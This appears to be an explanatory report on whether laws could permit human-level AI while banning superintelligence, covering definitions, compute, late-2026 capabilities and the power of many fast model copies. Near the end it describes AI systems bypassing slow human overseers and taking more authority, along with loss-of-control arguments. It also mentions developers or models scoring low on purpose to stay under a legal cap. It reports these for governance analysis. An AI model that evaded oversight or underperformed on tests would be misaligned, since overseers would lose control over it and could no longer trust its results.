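# Whether AI can be held at human level while superintelligence is forbidden

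## What it means to allow human-level AI and forbid superintelligence

Some proposals for governing artificial intelligence would let companies build general-purpose systems about as capable as people, but forbid them to build anything far more capable. Human-level AI, which many writers call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. A legislature could draw the line between the two, or states could agree on it by treaty. People who work on AI policy disagree sharply about whether anyone could keep AI from crossing it.

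Some writers use "human-level" to mean the level of a typical person and others the level of a top expert, and the two are far apart. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), uses the median human as its standard for AGI. It adds that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks, because current models are. Top-expert-level AI falls between AGI in that sense and superintelligence. It is at least as good as the best human experts in nearly every field, but not vastly better. Superintelligence also requires breadth, so DeepMind's AlphaGo does not qualify, because it was superhuman only at Go.

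### Why draw the line there

The case for setting the limit at human level starts with how much AI could do within it. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that, if recent trends continue, better chips and methods will together cut the computing cost of a given AI task by a factor of at least four each year. A task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and a little under $1,000 in ten. These savings don't require smarter models than the ones companies already run. Human-level systems could also do tasks that current models still fail at.

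Allowing human-level AI but forbidding superintelligence would mostly give up more distant benefits. Enthusiasts hope superintelligence could end all disease or reverse ageing, though Genewein and colleagues caution that even a superintelligence might not be able to do such things.

The main fear, loss of control, concerns AI above human level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Using evidence from before December 2025, the report judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. A superintelligence would have those capabilities almost by definition, since it would out-plan the people trying to supervise it. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*,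 a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre compares dealing with a superintelligence to negotiating with a more advanced civilization.

The appeal of allowing human-level AI while forbidding superintelligence is getting the abundance without the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whose group has written a plan for a pause, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people who want the growth have to avoid the risks that come with it.

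### The old argument that the gap is short

Doubts about stopping at human level are much older than proposals to do it. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces them to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that once machine thinking had started "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for this, first in 1959 and then in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

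Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good favoured building an ultraintelligent machine. A collection of Good's quotations on organism.earth includes the claim that human survival depends on building one early, and a forecast that someone would more likely than not do so within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that does little to weaken the argument. Good also called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell people how to control it. Many quotations omit that condition, though Gizmodo's includes it.

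Good's argument for an intelligence explosion starts with a machine that already far surpasses every human. Strictly read, it doesn't cover the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which is where the line would be drawn. A system that only equals people can also design machines, but so can human engineers, and they have not set off an explosion. Human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence only if it improved AI much faster than human researchers do.

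In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued that however long it takes to reach human level, the step from there to superintelligence "is likely to be much quicker". Bostrom's reasons were that machines can run faster than brains and are easy to copy, and that each copy starts with everything its predecessors learned. In the most extreme scenario, a machine rewrites itself in ever shorter cycles and reaches superintelligence within weeks or hours, although Bostrom left room for a more gradual transition. Bostrom's 2014 book of the same title defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Later definitions mostly keep both the large margin and the near-total breadth.

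### Computing power and the two stages of training

Enforcing a limit on AI requires something to measure, and the usual candidate is computing power, or compute. The unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine performs each second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to create a model. Inference compute is the computing power used to run the finished model. An owner with more inference compute can run more copies, run them faster, or let each one work longer on a problem before answering.

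The model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that set the strength of the connections between simple processing units. Training adjusts the weights, and for current language models it has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts text, fragment by fragment, across an enormous collection of documents, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that this simple process produces. The essay argues for using prediction quality as a shared measure between companies.

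After pretraining, developers usually train the model on some worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a grader (often another program) scores the attempts. The algorithm then changes the weights so that the behavior that scored well becomes more likely. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use, and less from making models bigger. A rule that covered only pretraining would therefore miss much of this progress.

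There is also algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods that yields more capability from the same computing power. Genewein and colleagues put it at about threefold a year over the past decade, and cite a separate estimate of about sixfold for modern models. Two other trends multiply with it. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, and spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year. The product is

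1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11,

which they round down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute".

A legal cap can stop growth in hardware and spending, but it does much less to stop improvements in methods. If a law froze training compute and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after five years a model trained at the cap would match one that needed 3^5 = 243 times as much compute when the law passed. With sixfold yearly progress, the figure would be 6^5, or nearly 7,800 times. Progress might well slow under a cap, since researchers also need chips to test new methods, but any improvement would still let developers train more capable models without exceeding a fixed cap.

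### Three ways the line could fail

Legislators may be unable to draw a line between AGI and superintelligence, because the two lie on a continuum with no natural break. Aguirre points out that people differ enormously in their ability at any given kind of intellectual work, so there is no single human level to match. Intelligence also has many dimensions, and an AI system can be far above people on some and well below them on others.

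Two descriptions of a bill now before the US Congress differ on whether human-level AI would be legal. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the bill in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Under that wording, human-level AI would be legal, at least if it posed no such threat. But it would be a crime under the wording in the sponsors' own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, and even systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

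Even if the drafting problem can be solved, permitted systems may together exceed the line, or improve past it. Aguirre's "bare baseline" for superintelligence is a large number of AGIs, each well above the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed and coordinating superbly. Genewein and colleagues also allow that a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. So a limit on each system may not limit what a data centre full of them can do, and the falling prices that spread the benefits of AI also make it cheaper to fill the data centre.

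Permitted systems could also lead to superintelligence by doing AI research, because they would help build better systems, which would do more research. Genewein and colleagues note that such a loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, but that in finite systems friction normally bends the curve into an S shape long before growth becomes extreme. Nobody knows at what point growth from AI research would slow in this way.

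Finally, a company or a state may cross the line on purpose, and the motives for doing so are strong. In the *Executive summary* of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre describes companies competing to capture a share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output by automating labour, and governments afraid that a rival will gain a decisive military advantage. Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. These penalties might well deter an American company but not a foreign government, so the bill would also commit the United States to seek agreements abroad. Support abroad is uneven. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 members of the British parliament asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban proposed by Alex Sobel, and that the government answered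 that this was not the right approach.

Each proposal has to solve all three of these problems, and solving one may not help with the others. For example, even an excellent definition would not stop a government from building a forbidden system in secret.

### The two positions

People who think the line is unstable usually want to stop sooner. Aguirre argues that a runaway in capability is likely once AI systems match human researchers at AI research, and that it has arguably already begun. If that is right, allowing human-level AI in practice means allowing superintelligence a little later. Aguirre would have developers instead build "Tool AI", systems that avoid combining high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. Aguirre thinks these could still transform medicine, science and education.

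The opposing position is that governments can control near-human systems for long enough to matter. Some people believe the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is naturally long. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, does not, but it thinks governments can lengthen it. In *AI 2040*, the scenario it recommends, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, explain that the extra decade gives people time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and to share out the benefits of AI without concentrating power in a few hands. On this view, the limit only has to last until that work is done, and systems near human level could do a good part of it.

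Aguirre and Kokotajlo agree that the gap is probably short if nobody intervenes, but they disagree about whether governments can lengthen it. If rapid progress depends mainly on huge quantities of chips, governments have a good way to slow it, because only a handful of companies make those chips. They have much less control if progress depends mainly on ideas, because a better training method needs no factory and is hard to suppress once people know it.

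### The proposals, from the lowest line to the highest

Proposals to prohibit general AI outright, such as Aguirre's call to close the "gates" to AGI, draw the line lowest. Bans that name only superintelligence draw it higher. The campaign group ControlAI asks for such a ban in *Superintelligent AI*, and Sobel has proposed one in Britain. Sanders and Casar's bill is also one by its title, though its summary is not worded that way. The AI 2040 plan would let development continue up to the level of top human experts and pause there. OpenAI would draw the line highest. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want to keep building smarter AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with limits that rise over time.

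## Where the AI systems of late 2026 fall on the line

The strongest AI systems of late 2026 can help prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, yet they sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. This unevenness makes them a good test of whether a legislature could draw a line at human level. Several definitions of AGI and superintelligence are in use, and they classify the same systems differently.

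### The competing definitions

OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. This definition leaves open which humans, how much work counts as "most", and whether manual work counts, even though cooks, nurses and builders do a lot of valuable work with their hands.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a lower bar called "minimal AGI", which is roughly a system that can do the mental tasks a typical person can. Genewein and colleagues, including Legg, apply their median-human standard to "most" cognitive tasks, which sets about the same bar.

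The usual definition of superintelligence compares a system with the best individual humans. Genewein and colleagues use a higher standard, an organisation of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably outperform such groups in virtually every field, and do it perhaps ten times faster. They fix the date because people become more capable as their tools improve, so an undated standard would keep rising, and in the extreme case people could match any superintelligence by first building one.

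Genewein and colleagues also say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, but not above it, would arguably be a form of superintelligence. So some of the people who would have to build the top-expert-level AI that the AI 2040 plan permits could consider it superintelligence.

### Where current systems beat people

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). It runs to 17 million lines, probably more than all the Lean code humans have written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.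 Nobody has a version that people can read, and Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages (Romero 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began work on the proof in an easier setting, then moved to another where two ideas could perhaps be combined, and that Claude made a key suggestion near the end. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes this as the general pattern, in which people still set the agenda, supply the first strategies and make sense of the results. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what an expert can do with Claude than of what Claude can do alone.

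Other results needed less human expertise. VentureBeat credits some recent proofs in combinatorics to a 16-year-old who ran a custom AI pipeline on a laptop. Genewein and colleagues cite a single batch of hundreds of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI. In October OpenAI also released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is intractable.

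In medicine, AI systems can be compared directly with doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier paper on Microsoft's diagnosis system, MAI-DxO, describes a test built from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system starts with a short summary of a case and must ask for any other information, such as a symptom or a test result. A separate AI model has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Participants are scored on both their final diagnosis and the cost of the visits and medical tests they used. MAI-DxO makes a language model act as a panel of physicians who debate the diagnosis and choose the next test.

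In results Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, the system got 83% of these cases right. General physicians got 22% right without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, Park (2026) reported in the Korean article *Better than a doctor*. On cases from an American emergency department, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The study did not test the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard, as Syzov (2026) noted in the Ukrainian article *Microsoft says its AI beats doctors at diagnosis in complex cases*. It was also a simulation that did not establish outcomes for patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), though a hospital study is planned. However, Syzov reports that much of the gain came from stronger underlying models, and that the best scores used OpenAI's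 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

Microsoft titled its 2026 announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Medicine is a single field, so the phrase contradicts the usual definition of superintelligence, which requires ability across many fields. A statute that used "superintelligence" without defining it would leave room for the same confusion.

### Where they fall short

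*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, presents a test of 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related versions. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The first question in each family had to be one that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 got wrong at least once in four tries, and it had to be simple enough that a failure would look absurd.

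The five best of the 18 models that Kelly and colleagues tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The five averaged 85.8% on a stricter score, which counted a family of questions only if the model got all four versions right across repeated tries. The highest stricter score was 92.4%, by a model that *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. All five scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they mostly have the abilities tested but don't use them consistently.

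Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, though only 58% of the questions (316 of 544) include images. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Letting the models reason for longer helped much less with these mistakes than with text.

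The researchers kept questions that some model had already failed, so the scores probably understate how reliable models are on everyday questions. But that selection doesn't seem to explain the visual weakness. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found consistent weaknesses, using 2,876 visual questions that its designers chose because they are easy for people, regardless of how models performed on them.

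Models do worse when they have to act on what they see. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested language models on ten household and light industrial tasks. The models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model got five practice attempts at each task, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

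GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting parts on a conveyor. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

These weaknesses may not last long. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) measures the share of tasks across five robot-control benchmarks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. General language models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of every system built specifically for robots.

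### How the verdict changes with the definition

| Definition | Whom the system has to match or beat | Do the best systems of late 2026 qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | A typical person, on most cognitive tasks | Arguably, unless it must also be reliable at every easy task |
| OpenAI's AGI | People doing most economically valuable work | Unclear for desk work; no if manual work has to be included |
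| Superintelligence, usual sense | The best humans, on virtually all intellectual tasks | No |
| Superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues use the word | Large organisations of experts, in virtually every field | No |

The first row is the hardest to judge. A typical person could not contribute to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or diagnose the journal's hardest cases, and GPT-6.2 Astra also answers nearly all of the easy questions. If "most cognitive tasks" means more than half, such a system seems to qualify. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless judge that current models are not yet general enough. They seem to read "most" as close to "all the ordinary ones", though their wording supports either reading.

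Current AI systems do not yet meet the definitions of superintelligence because they lack breadth. One could argue that Alpöge and Claude have already outdone a whole research field on a single problem, but a few persistent weaknesses are enough to keep current systems from qualifying. Suppose a future model could hack better than any security team and plan better than any general staff, but still did badly at counting objects and following paths in pictures. Its developer could argue that it did not exceed humans at virtually all tasks, and that a ban worded that way did not apply.

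A rule with looser wording has the opposite problem, because what it forbids depends on how a court reads it. The summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, for example, uses a test of matching or exceeding human performance. If "human" means a typical person, a prosecutor could make a fair case that GPT-6.2 Astra, which people use today, is already illegal. If it means the best expert in each field, companies could go on building much stronger systems for some time.

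### How near AI leaders say AGI is

The people building these systems also describe them ambiguously. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were openly talking about the arrival of AGI around the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned the same week that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

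Google DeepMind said that month that AGI was close, according to *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026). Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, expects AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, and that he has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. In the test, a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. Almost no human could do that, so the standard is far higher than Legg's. Legg expects his lower standard to be met sooner, and the news site Digg reported in November that he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

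Within a few months, OpenAI's leaders were talking as if AGI had arrived, while Hassabis put it two or three years away. They may disagree less about what the systems can do than this suggests, because they use "AGI" to mean different things. The forecasts deserve some weight even though they come from people with products to sell. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped*, scored predictions from the previous 18 months and found that the leaders of AI companies had been only slightly too optimistic. Most things they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting geopolitical events, had expected much slower progress than occurred.

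### What a legal definition would need

Defenders of a legal line can fairly point out that law often uses vague thresholds, but a vague threshold would be harder to use in a ban on superintelligence. Drivers have to take reasonable care, which nobody has ever defined exactly, and courts work out what it means case by case. That works because there are many drivers and a wrong decision about one of them does limited damage. A ban on superintelligence would produce very few cases, and if its supporters are right, the first violation might do so much damage that courts never get to rule on a second. Criminal penalties add another difficulty, since American courts can strike down a criminal law too vague for people to know what it forbids.

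Drink-driving law is probably a better model. Impairment is a matter of degree, but legislators chose a blood alcohol limit that police can measure. The limit is somewhat arbitrary but works because it tracks the danger well enough. For AI, regulators could look for a similar threshold in training compute or in perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. They could instead measure abilities directly, but the rule would then have to settle several questions that the definitions above leave open.

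A regulator would need to name a specific set of tasks, and should probably leave out tasks like laundry, since a system could escape human control without being able to do them. Genewein and colleagues can manage without such a list because they treat intelligence as a continuum, based on the Legg-Hutter score. This score is a theoretical average of a system's performance over every task a computer could pose, with simpler tasks weighted more heavily. For their purposes, it is enough that AGI and superintelligence are far apart on that scale.

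The tasks would also have to stay secret. Google keeps 432 of its 544 questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. A worse problem is that a company trying to stay under a legal limit would want low scores, whereas companies normally want high ones. The regulator would need some way to tell whether a model was doing its best.

The rule would also have to specify which people AI is compared with. MAI-DxO's 83% is far above the general physicians' score, but nobody knows how a team of specialists would have done on the same cases. The rule would need to state whether people may use reference books or AI tools, and from what date, and whether one correct answer is enough. People make careless mistakes on easy questions too, so a demand for perfect consistency should apply to people and AI alike.

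The hardest choice is what to do about uneven profiles. Imagine two systems and five tasks, with each system ranked against people. System A is at the 99th percentile on four tasks and the 10th on the fifth. System B is at the 60th percentile on all five. A's average is

(4 × 99 + 10) / 5 ≈ 81,

and B's is 60. A rule that bans any system with an average above 75 forbids A and allows B. A rule that bans any system above the median person on every task does the reverse: it forbids B, which is mediocre at everything, and allows A, which is close to the best in the world at four things out of five.

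Current systems look much more like A. If the worry is loss of control, it is hard to defend a rule that allows A because of one weakness, particularly in something like reading a neon sign. A regulator could instead set a separate limit for each dangerous ability, so that weakness in one area could not excuse strength in another. But that would replace the line at human level with a list of forbidden abilities, and current systems may already exceed people at some of them.

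## What many fast copies of a human-level system can do

A company with a legal human-level model could run a million copies of it instead of a thousand, or run each copy ten times faster. Neither step needs a new model, so a law that limits only models would allow both. If enough fast copies of a human-level system add up to a superintelligence, that law would unintentionally permit one.

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of a chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book, describes the three forms of superintelligence he distinguishes. A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that no other animal can. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. According to the EA Forum's entry on *collective superintelligence*,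 Bostrom counts such a group as superintelligent only if it vastly outperforms any current cognitive system across many very general domains.

A limit on individual models, whether it caps their training or their test scores, restrains quality superintelligence but not the speed or collective forms. Bostrom also thought that any of the three could eventually produce the others, since a large, fast group could do the research needed to design a smarter machine.

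Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level instances, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would amount to the step from AGI to superintelligence. They add that identical copies can also keep sharing what each one learns.

### How many copies the hardware could run

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. By a standard rule of thumb, a model needs about 2 operations per weight to produce a token (one multiplication and one addition). Training on a token takes about 6 operations per weight, because the algorithm also has to work out how to change each weight.

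Suppose a developer trains a model with N weights on D tokens in T seconds. The hardware performs 6ND operations in that time, or 6ND/T per second. A finished copy that handles r tokens per second needs 2Nr operations per second. The same hardware can therefore run

(6ND / T) / (2Nr) = 3D / (T × r)

copies. The size of the model cancels out. A larger model costs more to run, but the developer also needed more hardware to train it in the same time.

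As an illustration, take 50 trillion training tokens, 100 days of training (8.64 million seconds) and copies that write 10 tokens per second, roughly three times the pace of speech. The result is

3 × 5×10^13 / (8.64×10^6 × 10) ≈ 1.7 million copies.

At 100 tokens per second it is about 170,000. These inputs are round numbers and don't describe any particular model.

The real figure would be lower, partly because of memory. In training, chips can process all the tokens of a document at once, but a model writing text must finish each token before starting the next, and the chip must fetch the weights from memory each time. Genewein and colleagues warn that moving data can take longer than calculating with it. Each fetch can serve many copies, but every copy also needs memory for the text it is working on, so long documents can leave room for only a few copies.

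Long reasoning also lowers the figure, because models often write many tokens of reasoning for each token they act on. If a copy needs ten tokens for every useful one, and the hardware runs at a fifth of its training efficiency, the 1.7 million copies become about 35,000. The philosopher Toby Ord asks in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether costs are rising as fast as the length of the tasks that agents can do. If they are, an owner could afford far fewer copies for the hardest work.

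Even 35,000 copies would do a great deal of work. A copy that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks. If each copy matched an expert hour for hour, 1.7 million copies would equal about 7 million full-time experts. Genewein and colleagues use groups of experts working for ten years as their bar for superintelligence. If such a group had 30,000 members, it would do 300,000 years of work in that time. The 1.7 million copies would put in as many hours in about 15 days, and the 35,000 copies in about two years.

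### Why a million copies may not do a million times as much

Hours of labour can be a poor guide to results, partly because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 101 copies each answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A majority vote will almost never be wrong if their errors are independent, but it will be wrong as often as a single copy if they all make the same errors. Copies share their weights and training, so they probably have more blind spots in common than 101 people would.

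Some of the copies' errors are random, though, like many of the lapses on Google's test of easy questions, and a vote among the copies might correct those. Copies help most when a computer can check their answers. If one attempt at a proof has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct proof, and a proof checker can identify it.

Coordination also takes a lot of computation. If every copy reads what every other copy wrote, 30 copies have to read 30 × 29 = 870 messages in each round, and 1.7 million copies have to read about 3 trillion. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures the reading such debates require per "effective agent", a count that discounts redundant members. With 30 agents and a set of hard exam questions, debate used about 91,000 tokens of reading per effective agent, compared with 7,500 when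 agents only corrected their own work. The model tested had only 7 billion weights, so stronger models may waste less.

A million copies would need more structure than one big debate. Human organisations coordinate large numbers of people through layers of managers. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI groups might need fewer layers, because an AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee. But they consider it an open question whether near-identical models can gain from working together as people with different specialisms do.

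Trials with teams of AI agents show gains that shrink as the teams grow. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) compared single agents with teams of four or five on programming tasks. The teams did better work but cost more, and those whose members had to wait for one another took at least 3.5 times as long as one agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes tests by Anthropic in which teams of up to 100 copies of Claude Opus 5.5 worked on 24-hour tasks. Scores rose with team size, but by less and less. *Avalon-M1* also finds that as organisations of agents grow, each agent produces less code and more public communication on average.

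*AIRA_2* (2026) models the returns to extra AI research agents as logarithmic. On a purely logarithmic curve, going from 100 copies to 1.7 million would only about triple the gain. That is a very long extrapolation, since the largest experiment that *Avalon-M1* mentions used little more than a thousand agents.

### Steps that copies cannot share

Some steps have to wait for the result of the step before. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967, shows how much this matters. If a share p of a task can be divided among N workers and the rest must be done in sequence, the work goes faster by a factor of

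1 / ((1 − p) + p/N).

If 10% of a task has to be done in sequence (p = 0.9), ten copies speed it up 5.3 times and a hundred copies 9.2 times. A million copies speed it up just under ten times, and no number of copies can reach ten.

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested whether this holds for AI agents. It gave teams three jobs, including building a data-analysis pipeline, and varied how many steps depended on earlier ones. As the law predicts, teams generally gained most from extra members when the work was easy to divide, though results varied between models.

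Amdahl's law leaves out the effort spent on coordination, so *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) adds a term for it. If copies lose a fixed share of their effort to coordination, the maximum speedup stays the same. A million copies that lost 99% of their effort this way would still speed up the task above by a factor of 9.99. When copies are cheap, this loss matters much less than the 10% of the task that they cannot divide among themselves.

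Amdahl's law limits what an owner can gain from more copies, but faster copies also shorten the sequential part of the work. If each copy runs ten times as fast, the maximum speedup in the example rises from ten times to a hundred. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) also cites Gustafson's law as a counterpoint, since extra workers can take on more problems instead of finishing one problem sooner. OpenAI's batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts is an example. The paper treats human thinking as the step that agents cannot share, but a human-level system could presumably do much of that thinking too.

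Neither more copies nor faster ones shorten the wait for physical processes. A 100-day project might consist of 90 days of thinking that copies can share, five days of thinking that must be done in sequence, and five days of waiting for cells to grow. A million copies running at ten times the speed would cut the first part to almost nothing and the second to half a day. The cells would still need five days, so the project would take five and a half days, about 18 times faster. No amount of extra computing could make it more than 20 times faster.

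Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated this effect with an agent that looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis after another. A more intelligent agent picks a promising hypothesis more often, but its tests take just as long. An agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in a laboratory, and 9.4 when they were a hundred times faster, as in software. An agent that chose well 90% of the time finished at most 8.9 times sooner than one that chose well 10% of the time and otherwise guessed.

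That last figure depends heavily on the setup. The ceiling in Luuk's model is the ratio of the two agents' skill, which Luuk set at 0.9 to 0.1. The model also has a single agent running one test at a time, while a million copies with enough laboratories could run many at once. Neither objection affects the point about waiting, because a month-long test takes a month regardless of the agents' skill or number.

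Copying is therefore most dangerous in work that divides easily and that a computer can check, such as searching software for security flaws. A million copies could probably outdo any human organisation at that. They would have a much smaller advantage in developing a drug, because trials in patients take years. Such a group would not be superintelligent in the usual sense, but it could still be very dangerous.

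### When the overseers are fifty times slower

Someone would also have to supervise the copies. In *Control Inversion* (2025), Aguirre argues that people could not keep meaningful control of a superintelligence. Meaningful control here means being able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, overrule its decisions and shut it down. Part of his argument concerns systems that out-think people, but another part depends mainly on speed and so also applies to fast copies of a human-level system.

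Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the rate of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, the company goes through 400 hours, or ten working weeks. An hour-long meeting delays the staff by more than a working week. In *Import AI 435* (2025), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes how the staff mean well but cannot wait for every decision. They therefore bypass the executive and give themselves more and more authority. Clark finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

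The argument matters for a limit set at human level because the staff in this story don't have to be disloyal or especially clever. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) also concludes that people can lose some degree of control to AI far below superintelligence. Competition would make the problem worse, because a company that waited for human approval would fall behind one that did not. Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence may be technically possible if developers formally verified their systems and expanded their abilities gradually, but says this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice.

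The best reply is that overseers can control what a system does without keeping up with everything it thinks. A slow executive who has to sign every payment still controls the payments. Luuk tested a version of this by making some steps in the simulation wait for authorisation. In the software setting, the better agent's advantage over the weaker one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. The delays added proportionally more to the better agent's total time because it wasted little time on anything else. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict what AI systems can do and know, and worry less about how intelligent they are.

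Human approval works best for a short list of easily recognised actions, such as moving money or operating laboratory equipment. It works less well for a long plan in which each step looks harmless. An approver who must review ten weeks of work every morning may sign without understanding it. Fast AI reviewers could help, but if they are copies of the same model they may miss the same faults. Luuk accepts that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, which has no slow physical step at which to stop a system.

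Even where approval works, it works by slowing the system down, so the owner loses much of the benefit of running it fast. Anyone who answers Aguirre this way accepts that limiting the model is not enough and that someone must also limit how it runs.

### What a limit on running capacity would add

A rule on individual models also works poorly for groups whose members differ. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute that an intelligence explosion would not require AGI agents. Genewein and colleagues draw on his work to suggest that superintelligence could emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing it. One service might write code, another plan experiments and a third negotiate contracts. Each could pass a test for narrowness even if together they did the work of a whole company. There is still little evidence for this, and Genewein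 and colleagues say that today's AI groups often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising.

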